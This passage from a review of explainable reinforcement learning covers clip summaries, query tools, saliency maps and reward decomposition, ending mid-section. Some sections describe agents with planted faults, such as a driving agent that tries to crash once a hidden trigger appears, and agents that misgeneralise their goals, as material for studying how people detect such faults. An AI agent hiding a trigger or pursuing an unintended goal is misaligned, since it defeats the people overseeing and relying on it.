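Sequeira and Gervasio, in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, asked more detailed questions about three agents that played Frogger. In this game, a frog crosses a road and then jumps between logs on a river to reach lily pads. The best agent reached level 4.6 on average. A cautious agent, which could see cars from much further away, often ran out of moves and averaged level 2.0. The third agent was trained with a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the reward for reaching a lily pad, and never got past level 1.

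Sequeira and Gervasio's program picked clips using properties of states that they call interestingness elements. High points are states that the agent values at least as much as any state that can come next, and low points are states that it values no more than any state that can come next. In certain states, the agent nearly always took the same action, while in uncertain states its actions varied. The program also counted visits to find states that the agent reached often or rarely. Six summaries showed four clips of one kind each, and three had equal numbers of clips of two opposite kinds. Another had one clip of each of the six kinds, and the last showed a single sequence from a low point to a high point.

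The researchers analysed answers from 77 of the 82 participants, each of whom saw six of the eleven kinds of summary. Participants thought they were watching different players and did not know that the players were programs. The table shows how far their answers were from the agents' actual records, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible difference. The last two columns concern how the three agents compared with one another.

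| Clips shown | Where the cautious agent needs practice | Which agents can reach advanced levels | Which agents need help |
|---|---|---|---|
| High points | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Low points | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| High and low points | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
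| Frequent and infrequent | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Low-to-high sequence | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who watched clips of frequent states judged the agents' relative capabilities almost perfectly but were badly wrong about which agents needed help. Clips of infrequent states had the opposite effect. A mixture of the two worked well for both judgments and also showed where the cautious agent struggled.

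Clips of high points and certain states hid that agent's weaknesses. Clips of low points revealed them, but people who saw only those clips underrated the best agent and tended to think all three agents failed equally. People who saw one clip of each kind also underrated the agents, so more variety was not always better. Sequeira and Gervasio think the mixture confused viewers, and half of its clips showed rare or difficult situations. The single sequence gave a fairly accurate impression of the agents' relative ability, and its viewers were the most confident. Each row averages the answers of about 42 people, so small differences between rows mean little.

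No selection scored well on where the third agent needed practice, partly because of how the researchers scored the answers. They measured need for practice by where an agent died. This agent never entered the river, so it never died there, and cars usually hit it while it waited on the grass between the road and the river. A viewer who correctly answered that it needed practice on the river would have been marked wrong.

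### Letting viewers ask for clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users choose which clips to see, whereas a program chooses them in HIGHLIGHTS and the Frogger summaries. The system records many runs and labels each state with simple facts defined by an expert in the task, such as "lane 1" or "behind a car". The user then uses drop-down menus to pick a starting situation, an ending situation and a condition on what happens between them. For a simulated car on a motorway, a user might request clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4, with another car in front throughout.

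The system translates the query into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language that uses terms such as "eventually" and "until" to describe order in time. It then builds a simple machine that reads a recorded run one state at a time and stops when it reaches the end of a matching stretch. A reversed version reads backwards from there to find the beginning. The motorway menus allow 30,000 different queries, and the search itself takes about a fifth of a second.

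Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could use the queries. They analysed answers from 38 participants, who matched queries to videos and descriptions in six questions with four options each. Participants beat chance on every question and scored about 90% on four of them. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. The study did not measure whether participants understood the agent.

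In the second study, 13 graduate students examined a faulty driving agent. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. To find this trigger, eight students used ASQ-IT and five watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. The researchers scored their answers from 0 to 3, with 3 for the exact trigger.

| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
|---|---|---|
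| Average score after two example clips | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after using the system | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Final answers that named the exact trigger | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Average number of videos watched in the final task | 30 | 47 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses, but three of its members abandoned the correct trigger for a more general, only partly correct answer. They complained that the clips often showed the moments before a crash but not the event that caused it. ASQ-IT users could test a guess by asking for clips with the suspected trigger and then for clips with only part of it. The groups are too small to show that ASQ-IT leads to more correct answers, and one of the researchers sat with every participant. The study gives better evidence of how people used ASQ-IT. Six of its eight users revised their first guess, and four of those six improved their score.

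Viewers who choose their own clips can still create a biased sample. One participant asked for runs that ended in lane 1 to see whether the agent could handle the manoeuvre, and the researcher had to explain that failed attempts would not appear. Someone who asked for clips in which the cleaning robot starts beside a vase and finishes with the vase intact would see only successes, even if the robot usually broke the vase. The menus also limit what people can ask for. Several participants wanted to specify the car's speed, but the menus had no option for it.

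### Ranking whole runs

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (December 2025) rank complete trajectories instead of single moments. They multiply the importance measure from HIGHLIGHTS by a second term and average the result over the run. They tried several versions of this term and preferred one that uses the agent's value estimate to measure how close it is to the goal. A run therefore ranks highly if it contains many important choices in states with high estimated value.

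The researchers tested the method on runs collected throughout training, when an agent produces both good and bad attempts. In LunarLander, a spacecraft landing game, the five top-ranked runs earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. Runs selected by averaging the HIGHLIGHTS measure alone earned 117 and reached the limit of 1,000 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, the top five runs took 68.8 steps on average, compared with 70.0. When the researchers forced the agent to take different actions along the best run, the outcomes were worse.

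Clifford and colleagues report only computational experiments, so it is unknown whether watching the selected runs helps people understand an agent better. The method is designed to find the agent's best behaviour, and the Frogger study suggests that viewers who saw only that would miss the agent's weaknesses. The method is also less informative about a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly identical in quality.

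### What clips can settle

A clip shows what the agent did in the states on screen. If the policy involves chance, the agent may act differently the next time it reaches the same state. The clip does not show why the agent acted that way or what it would do in other situations, and viewers tend to fill these gaps themselves. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that some of their participants relied on beliefs about how a normal person plays Frogger.

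Research on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, shows that a sensible inference from clips can be badly wrong. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

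In every successful training run, the agent avoids danger and collects the coin at the right end of the level. An agent trying to reach the coin and an agent trying to go right would be equally likely to produce this footage, so watching more such clips should not change a viewer's belief about which goal is correct. A clip with the coin in the middle of the level would be far more informative.

A better selection algorithm cannot find that clip if the agent has never played such a level. Even if the recordings included such a level, an algorithm that relied on the agent's value estimates might miss the clip. Langosco and colleagues compared value estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin and found that the coin made no discernible difference, so the algorithm would probably not rate the moment the agent passed a coin as important.

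The researchers found similar failures in other games. An agent that had learned to reach cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A third earned reward only for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key looked like a sensible step towards the goal. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless.

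Seeing an agent in a new environment can rule out one explanation of its behaviour and leave others. The CoinRun agent might simply have been moving right, or it might have been heading for the wall at the end of each level. To distinguish between these explanations, Langosco and colleagues built a level with a wall that the agent could pass through. It went through in all 114 cases, which supports the first explanation. HIGHLIGHTS and ASQ-IT cannot create such a test because they only search runs that the agent has already made.

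Information about training can also help viewers decide how far to trust what they infer from clips. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it in new levels. In the *Goal Misgeneralization* replication, agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. Viewers might not notice either change from a handful of clips, since the coin would still be at or near the right-hand end in most of them.

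## Saliency maps and attention displays

Langosco and colleagues checked whether the coin mattered to the CoinRun agent by comparing its value estimates for images with and without a coin. A saliency map applies a similar comparison to every region of a single image and colours the regions that most affect the agent's output.

### How the maps are made

Gradient maps measure how fast the output changes when a pixel changes very slightly. For a Q-value, the score of each pixel is

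w = ∂Q(s, a) / ∂s

and a large positive or negative score makes the pixel salient. These maps are quick to compute but often hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, explain that the small changes with the largest effect on the output may not resemble anything that can happen in the game.

Their own method blurs one region at a time and measures how the output changes. The altered image is

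I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

where I is the original image, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen pixel and fades with distance. A blur over the ball in Pong leaves the agent less certain where the ball is, whereas a grey square would add edges that were not there before. The saliency of the region is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π(I) is the list of raw action scores that the network produces before converting them to probabilities. The double bars mean that the program squares the change in each score and adds the squares. It repeats this calculation at every fifth pixel across and down. The program makes a second map, the value map, in the same way from the agent's estimate of future reward. The researchers display the action map in blue and the value map in red.

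The program blurs only the latest frame. An agent with memory may still have information about the ball from earlier frames, so an uncoloured region does not prove that the agent ignores what is there.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, work with whole objects instead of pixels. Their program finds each object by matching it to a small template picture, paints over it in the background colour, and records the change in the Q-value of the chosen action:

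w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

where s′ is the state without the object. A positive score means that the object raises the expected reward, and a negative score means that it lowers it. A blur map loses this distinction because squaring removes the sign.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) argues that both methods highlight things unrelated to the chosen action. In one of its chess positions, removing White's queen changes the value of every move by about the same amount, so both methods mark the queen as salient even though it plays no part in the tactic. Removing a black pawn makes a different move more attractive, which also registers as a change in policy.

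Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), begins by turning Q-values into shares, using the formula from Choudhury and colleagues' model of a viewer with α set to 1:

P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

Specificity is the drop in the chosen action's share when the program removes a feature: Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), where â is the chosen action. This stays near zero for the queen, because a uniform change in the Q-values leaves the shares as they were. For relevance, the program leaves out the chosen action, calculates the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, and measures how much these change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical and has no upper limit. SARFA converts it to K = 1 / (1 + D) and combines the two quantities:

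S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is a harmonic mean, so the score is low if either quantity is low.

Other researchers build an attention module into the network. The module gives each region of the image a weight and passes information onwards in proportion to it, so the weights provide a map without any blurring or masking. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, point out that this means altering and retraining the network, so it cannot explain an existing agent that lacks such a module. A high weight also shows only that information from a region reached later layers, which may use it in any way or hardly at all.

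### One room, three different maps

Suppose the cleaning robot is on its starting square and its network estimates Q-values accurately even when an object is missing. The table shows what happens when a program paints over each object in turn. The "Squared change" column uses the two Q-values in place of the network's raw action scores. Only two moves are available, so the single alternative to "up" always has a share of 1 among the alternatives, which makes D equal 0 and K equal 1.

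| Object removed | Q-value of "up" | Q-value of "right" | Squared change | Object masking | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.18 | | | |
| Vase | 0.95 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Dirt | 0.59 | -0.27 | 0.17 | 0.36 | not salient |
| Exit | 0.36 | -0.55 | 0.44 | 0.59 | not salient |

Removing the vase lowers the share of "up" from 0.685 to 0.444. Δp is therefore 0.241, and the SARFA score is 2 × 0.241 / 1.241, or 0.39. Removing the dirt or the exit slightly increases the share of "up", so neither counts in favour of that move.

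The robot goes up because of the vase, but object masking gives the vase a score of zero, since removing it changes the value of going right and not the value of going up. The squared change ranks the vase first and the exit a close second, although the robot would still go up without the exit. All three calculations are correct but measure different things, and a viewer who sees only the colours cannot tell which one they show.

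The robot that always starts by going up may have the same Q-values with or without the vase. If so, the vase scores zero under all three methods. SARFA and the squared change would then distinguish this robot from one that responds to vases, and would show that the sentence "moves up to avoid the vase" is false. This works only if the network treats the painted square as ordinary floor.

### What people learned from the maps

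Greydanus and colleagues tested whether maps could reveal a fault they had planted. In three Atari games, they added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed which move an expert agent would most likely make. They trained one group of agents to copy the expert with these hints, and a control group to copy it with random hints. Both groups scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

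In a survey, 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and then watched the same videos with saliency maps. Without maps, 67.7% thought the agent with real hints relied mainly on the ball. With maps, 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels (the matching figures are a coincidence). The share who judged the control agent more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1%, but about a quarter still chose the agent that depended on hints.

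Everyone saw the maps second, so some of the improvement in judging robustness may have come from watching the videos twice. A second viewing is unlikely to explain why so many people named the hint pixels, but this map was also easy to interpret. The hints were separate from the game and had only one plausible use, so a viewer who noticed the colour there had little left to infer.

Iyer and colleagues gave 40 people harder tasks with Ms. Pacman. In the matching task, participants watched a five-second clip twice, then saw three frames of object saliency and judged whether they came from that clip. Participants could connect the maps with gameplay, but not reliably, as they were right 61.0% of the time when chance was 50%. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

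Participants who judged a map to be a match also explained Pacman's move. Iyer and colleagues planned to check whether these explanations agreed with the maps, but report no overall score. In the prediction task, one group saw screenshots from just before a decision and the other saw the corresponding maps. The map group predicted 58.0% of moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, but the difference was not significant.

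The averages combine situations with very different results. In one trial, Pacman could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. 75% of the people who saw screenshots expected her to go for the cherry, whereas 60% of those who saw maps correctly expected her to continue down. In another trial, people who saw screenshots made better predictions. The maps left out the maze walls and the identity of the objects, so the comparison does not show how well people could have predicted with a map and a screenshot together.

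Puri and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people solve chess puzzles. They showed 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a good club player.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

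Players did better with SARFA maps than with no map, and much worse with object-masking or blur maps. Puri and colleagues write that the object-masking maps were slightly better than none, but their figures show that players did worse with them. They observed that the blur maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic.

A map that highlights the important pieces hints at the solution, so solving more puzzles does not show that players understood how the chess program chose its moves. In a second test, SARFA agreed better than the other methods with the pieces that three expert players had marked as important in 100 puzzles, but this does not show understanding either. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) points out that such a test measures agreement with human reasoning, not with the agent's.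 Towers and colleagues' goal-identification study, which included SARFA maps, tests understanding more directly.

### From a bright region to a claim about the agent

Researchers have drawn much bolder conclusions from saliency maps than these participants did. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. In all 46, researchers took a salient area as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three of the claims were supported by further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested as written, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

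In Breakout, skilled agents often knock a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. If the gap in the bricks lights up on a blur map, the map shows only that blurring those pixels changes the network's output in that frame. A viewer who concludes that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels is going beyond what the map shows.

The game would also never produce the blurred image. The network was not trained on such images, so its reaction may not show how it responds to real changes in the wall.

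Even if the reaction is genuine, the same pixels can be described as a tunnel, the left side of the wall, a dark patch, or a certain number of missing bricks. The agent may respond to any of these, and the viewer picks "tunnel" because that is how people think about the game. Supporting that description would require evidence that the agent responds similarly to tunnels elsewhere but not to other dark patches, and a single frame provides neither.

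Whether the agent aims at the tunnel is a further question, because a tunnel could raise its estimate of future reward without affecting how it moves the paddle. To show that the agent aims, someone has to move the tunnel and see whether the agent sends the ball to the new place.

Atrey and colleagues propose a template that makes each of these steps explicit:

{concepts X} are salient → the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

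For Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball there. Stating the claim this way makes it testable, because the viewer can change the bricks and check whether the agent responds as predicted.

### Testing the claims by changing the game

Atrey and colleagues made such changes with Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state. They could move a whole wall of bricks and have the game draw a normal image of the result. They distinguish these edits from distortions such as blurring, which change the pixels without changing the game, and from "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally change something else that matters. They tested three claims using gradient, blur and object-masking maps.

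In their first test, Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways in Breakout. They expected the tunnel to stay about equally salient if the agent recognised tunnels in general. The tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. Atrey and colleagues present these results in graphs and images without a summary statistic, and conclude that saliency depended heavily on location.

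That is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, but the test measured changes in the saliency map, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim at tunnels everywhere and still be more sensitive to blurred pixels on one side of the screen.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, possibly because the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers, keeping it fixed, and making it count down from 3,000. They followed 50 samples for up to 1,000 steps each.

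The agent earned less reward after these changes, often because it died early, and the size of the drop varied. The saliency of the score display hardly changed. For object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its table shows that three of the four were significant, so there was a weak relationship.

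The map correctly highlighted the score as important, since changing the score affected how well the agent played. But it did not show what the agent used the score for, and similar maps appeared at quite different levels of performance.

The third claim was that enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached, because the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues first measured this over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved enemies closer and further away. If the claim were true, saliency and distance should have a clearly negative correlation. The table shows the range of correlations across five enemies.

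| Type of map | Correlation in ordinary play | Correlation after moving enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object masking | -0.30 to 0.12 | -0.06 to 0.04 |
| Blur | -0.32 to -0.19 | -0.13 to 0.13 |
| Gradient | -0.15 to -0.06 | 0 |

The blur maps showed a modest relationship in ordinary play. It largely disappeared when the researchers controlled the distance, which suggests that something else about those moments had produced it. The samples for four of the enemies were smaller in this second part, so a weak effect could have been missed. The test also concerns only the map, and an agent might avoid enemies well without becoming more sensitive to them at close range.

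### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are still useful for exploring an agent's behaviour and forming hypotheses, which researchers then need to test in other ways.

Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their weak Ms. Pacman agents responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts. They then checked the reward function and found that being caught by a ghost earned zero reward rather than a penalty. In another study that Atrey and colleagues discuss, maps suggested that an agent had memorised its route through the same game. The researchers placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it.

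In both cases, the evidence for the final conclusion came from the reward function and the agent's behaviour in an altered maze, not from the map. The map saved time by indicating where to look. It is unclear how much time maps save overall, because these successes do not show how often hypotheses drawn from maps are wrong, or whether watching ordinary clips would have led to the same hypotheses.

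How useful maps are for exploration also depends on whether people run the follow-up test, which the survey suggests they rarely do. Someone who already believes that the agent avoids ghosts may take a bright ghost on the map as confirmation. A tester using maps to look for faults should therefore write down what would count against a hypothesis before changing the game.

### Whether maps depend on what the agent learned

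Users cannot form useful hypotheses about an agent from a saliency map that would look the same for an untrained agent. Researchers test for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and recalculating the map. In earlier experiments with image classifiers, the maps from some methods barely changed.

Huber and colleagues ran this test on five perturbation methods, including SARFA and the blur method, using deep Q-networks for four Atari games. They randomised the layers one after another, starting with the output layer, and compared the new maps with the originals in 1,000 states per game. Maps from LIME, a general-purpose method that hides whole segments of an image, kept outlines very similar to those of the originals. This may be because the segments come from the image and stay in the same places whatever the network has learned.

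The blur method depended less on the weights of the output layer than a simpler method that covers patches of the image does. This is a serious weakness, because the output layer turns what the network has detected into values for particular actions. The blur method may depend less on these weights because its score adds up changes across all actions. If a blur strongly affects the layer before the output, the total will usually be large even when the output weights are random. To look for the cause, Huber and colleagues tried one version with black patches and another that considered only the chosen action.

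Huber and colleagues note that the test only identifies methods that do not work at all, so a map that passes may still be unfaithful. They therefore also started with a completely obscured image and uncovered about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, beginning with the most salient. If the map is faithful, the agent's original output should return quickly. The methods performed differently depending on whether the researchers measured the value of the whole situation or the advantage of one action over others. These can differ because something like the exit in the robot's room is worth a lot whichever way the robot goes, so it can raise the value of the situation without giving any action an advantage.

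### Human and machine attention

Another way to judge a map is to compare it with where people look. Guo and colleagues did this for six Atari games, using eye-tracking data from expert players. The agents reached situations that the experts had not, so the researchers trained a network to predict human gaze in any frame. They compared its predictions with blur maps of agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

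The correlation between the agents' maps and predicted human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. The maps had some similarity to human gaze before training because even an untrained network reacts to bright or high-contrast parts of an image. During training, this similarity correlated with game scores, at 0.813 on average. Both tend to rise as an agent learns, so this correlation does not show that looking at the same things as people makes an agent play better.

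The correlation of 0.320 with human gaze is also low. By comparison, maps from agents that differed only in their random starting conditions correlated at 0.924 with each other, so the agents had evidently learned similar sensitivities. The human gaze maps were themselves estimates, from a predictor whose correlation with real gaze was 0.562. People can also keep track of objects without looking at them. Guo and colleagues found that Breakout agents that gave distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones were sensitive to the display of remaining lives, which human players rarely look at.

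Guo and colleagues also examined frames from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps became less like human gaze, and in one example the agent failed to respond to an enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps became more like human gaze. They suggest that the Montezuma's Revenge agents failed to notice important objects, while the agents in the other two games noticed them but made bad decisions. This distinction is useful for sorting failures for further study, but a ghost that is bright on the map shows only that the ghost affects the agent's output. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are dangerous could produce the same map.

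### Following attention through training

Most saliency studies examine a few frames from a trained agent. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how saliency maps change as agents learn. Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the network's output among the neurons in each earlier layer according to their contribution, until each input pixel has a score. They then added up the pixel scores within each object, such as the ball or the paddle. They call each object's share "attention", although these networks have no attention module. They used the same 50 images throughout training, so any change in the shares had to come from the network.

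In Breakout, agents trained with four different algorithms soon shifted attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their rewards noticeably improved. Measuring attention, like the Insight signal that Hilpert and colleagues proposed, could therefore reveal learning before a viewer could see it in the agent's behaviour.

The algorithms later diverged, with bricks receiving about 60% of attention in agents trained with DQN and a related method, QR-DQN, but only about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored around 400, so performance alone would not have revealed the difference.

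Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks to test what the difference meant. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at points during training, while the other agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score and the upper wall had no measurable effect on any agent. This is stronger evidence than a change in a saliency map because it tests a prediction about how well the agents would play. It shows that the DQN and QR-DQN agents depended on the appearance of the bricks, but not whether they recognised anything like a tunnel.

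The researchers traced part of the effect to the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. Larger buffers increased attention to the bricks from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with the new colours, but this difference was less clear for QR-DQN.

In a version of Pong with two balls, agents gave some attention to both, even though only one earned any reward. Beylier and colleagues set up 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents most often went for the ball that had received more attention, but they sometimes chose the unrewarded one. Swapping the colours of the balls made no difference. A viewer who saw an agent chase the unrewarded ball might reasonably conclude that it earned points.

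The main patterns also appeared with gradient, smoothed gradient and blur maps, but the amounts of saliency differed. These methods placed more than 60% of saliency on the background of the Pong screen, and smoothed gradients exaggerated the importance of the bricks for some Breakout agents. Doubling the ball's size increased its share of attention even before training, so a large object can look important simply because it covers more pixels. It is therefore safer to compare agents that see the same images than to compare objects within one map.

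Someone also has to choose the objects to measure in advance, which can hide relationships between them. An agent may act on the distance between the ball and the paddle, but that distance is not an object and has no pixels of its own. If the cleaning robot acted on its distance from the vase, a map might colour both the robot and the vase, but the map could look the same if the robot responded to each of them separately.

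## Value estimates and predicted rewards

Several saliency methods measure how much a Q-value changes when part of the image is removed. A display can also show the Q-values themselves, such as "up 0.95, right 0.18" for the cleaning robot. The difference between these two values is how much more reward the agent expects from moving up than from moving right.

Each number is an average over everything that might follow the action. Suppose the robot is in a new room where the run ends as soon as it reaches dirt, a vase or the exit, and rewards are not discounted. Going left always leads to dirt worth 0.5. Going right takes the robot over a slippery floor, where it has a 75% chance of reaching the exit (+1.0) and a 25% chance of sliding into a vase (-1.0).

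Q(left) = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Q(right) = 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × (-1.0) = 0.5

The display shows 0.5 for both actions, so the robot has no reason to prefer either, although the owner of the vase does. The robot never actually earns 0.5 by going right, since every run to the right ends with either 1.0 or -1.0. The number doesn't show this variation, where the reward comes from, or when it arrives.

The scale is arbitrary too, so a viewer who doesn't know the size of the rewards can't tell whether 0.5 is good.

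### Why values do not reveal the expected future

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that no method of inferring a trained agent's expected outcomes from its Q-values is reliable for every agent.

Their proof uses a small counterexample. A Q-learning agent chooses between an upper and a lower branch, each of which then offers an action worth 2 and an action worth 1. The environment is deterministic, rewards are not discounted, and the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. The best return is 2 on both branches, so the value of the starting point does not show which branch the agent expects to take. The robot that earns nothing for dirt faces the same kind of tie on the square above the dirt.

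The theorem assumes that the environment has more than one optimal policy and that the values are the only evidence. The second assumption matters because a viewer with a map of the branches and the full table of Q-values could trace what the agent would do after either first move, though not which branch it would choose, since that choice is arbitrary.

Yau and colleagues use a counterexample to show that a method that works from the values after training cannot guarantee a correct answer in general. They also word the theorem more broadly, as if it ruled out explanations in every environment with several optimal policies, but one counterexample cannot establish that. The method may still succeed for a particular agent. Even if an agent has only one optimal policy, a single displayed number can be ambiguous, since 0.5 fits both a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and a gamble that averages 0.5.

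### Recording expected outcomes during training

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside each Q-value, their program keeps a "belief map", H, which estimates how often the agent will visit each state and take each action there in the rest of the run. With discounting, later visits count for less. The program updates the map whenever it updates the Q-value:

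H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) is a map with 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The formula follows the Q-learning update but counts visits instead of rewards.

In the slippery room, the map for "left" would settle near 1 at the dirt, and the map for "right" near 0.75 at the exit and 0.25 at the vase. Multiplying each entry by the reward there and adding the results gives 0.5 for both actions, but the maps show how their outcomes differ. Yau and colleagues prove that this calculation gives the Q-value after every update, provided that the map and the Q-value both start at zero and each state and action has a fixed reward.

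A neural network starts with random weights, so the guarantee does not cover deep Q-networks. For these, the researchers trained a second network to estimate the map. They warn that its errors could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent. The method also works best in small environments whose states are easy to draw.

They demonstrated it on blackjack, on balancing a pole on a cart, and on a simulated taxi that collects and delivers a passenger, but did not test it with users. The taxi's map overlaid its possible routes, including the trips to the passenger and to the destination, so it did not show their order. As the taxi drove, the map narrowed to the shortest route. At one point, comparing the maps for the best and second-best actions revealed two equally good routes, as in the proof. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo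 and Inam, 2025) addresses the missing order by explaining an action through the sequence of outcomes expected to follow it.

### Splitting a value by source of reward

A belief map can have an entry for every state and action, which is more than most people can read. Reward decomposition groups the same future by what earns or costs the agent reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed it in 2019 as a way to compare actions in terms of trade-offs. The designer first writes the reward function as a sum with one part for each source c, and the agent then learns a separate Q-value for each part:

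R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a network with shared lower layers and a separate output for each source of reward. Researchers originally used this design to make learning more efficient.

The parts add up to the agent's Q-value only if they all describe the same future, so each part's update has to use the next action that is best overall. If the exit part were computed as if the robot would head for the exit, and the dirt part as if it would head for the dirt, the sum might describe an impossible run.

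In the slippery room, the 0.5 for "left" comes entirely from dirt, while the 0.5 for "right" combines +0.75 from the exit and -0.25 from the vase. The owner can now see that only "right" puts the vase at risk.

Subtracting the parts for one action from the parts for another gives a "reward difference explanation". In the robot's first room, with discounting, going up rather than right lowers the expected reward from dirt by 0.09 and from the exit by 0.14, but avoids a penalty of 1.00 for the vase. Juozapaitis and colleagues also introduced minimal sufficient explanations, which keep the fewest advantages needed to outweigh all the disadvantages; here, avoiding the vase penalty is enough.

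The parts are still averages. The -0.25 might mean a one-in-four chance of breaking a vase or a guaranteed scratch with a penalty of 0.25, and a viewer needs to know the size of each penalty to tell which. The parts also don't show which outcomes occur together. If breaking a vase didn't end the run, the same two parts could describe a robot that breaks vases on its way to the exit or one that breaks them only in runs where it never reaches the exit. With discounting, a small part may also come from a large reward far in the future.

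The labels can also mislead, because they name sources of reward in training that the agent may not recognise. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent earned reward only for reaching the coin, so a decomposition would attribute all its expected reward to "coin". The bar would stay high in levels where the agent ran past the coin to the right-hand end, and a viewer would probably conclude that the agent was trying to reach the coin.

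Someone also has to divide the reward function into parts. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model does this by reading the function's Python code, identifying its meaningful components, and rewriting the code to return them separately. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends reward decomposition to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together, and uses the parts to help find out why learning fails. Designers can act on this information by changing the rewards, but Milani and colleagues think reward-based explanations need further steps before other people can act on them. Anderson and colleagues display the parts as "reward bars", which they tested alone and with saliency maps.

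### Splitting a value by time

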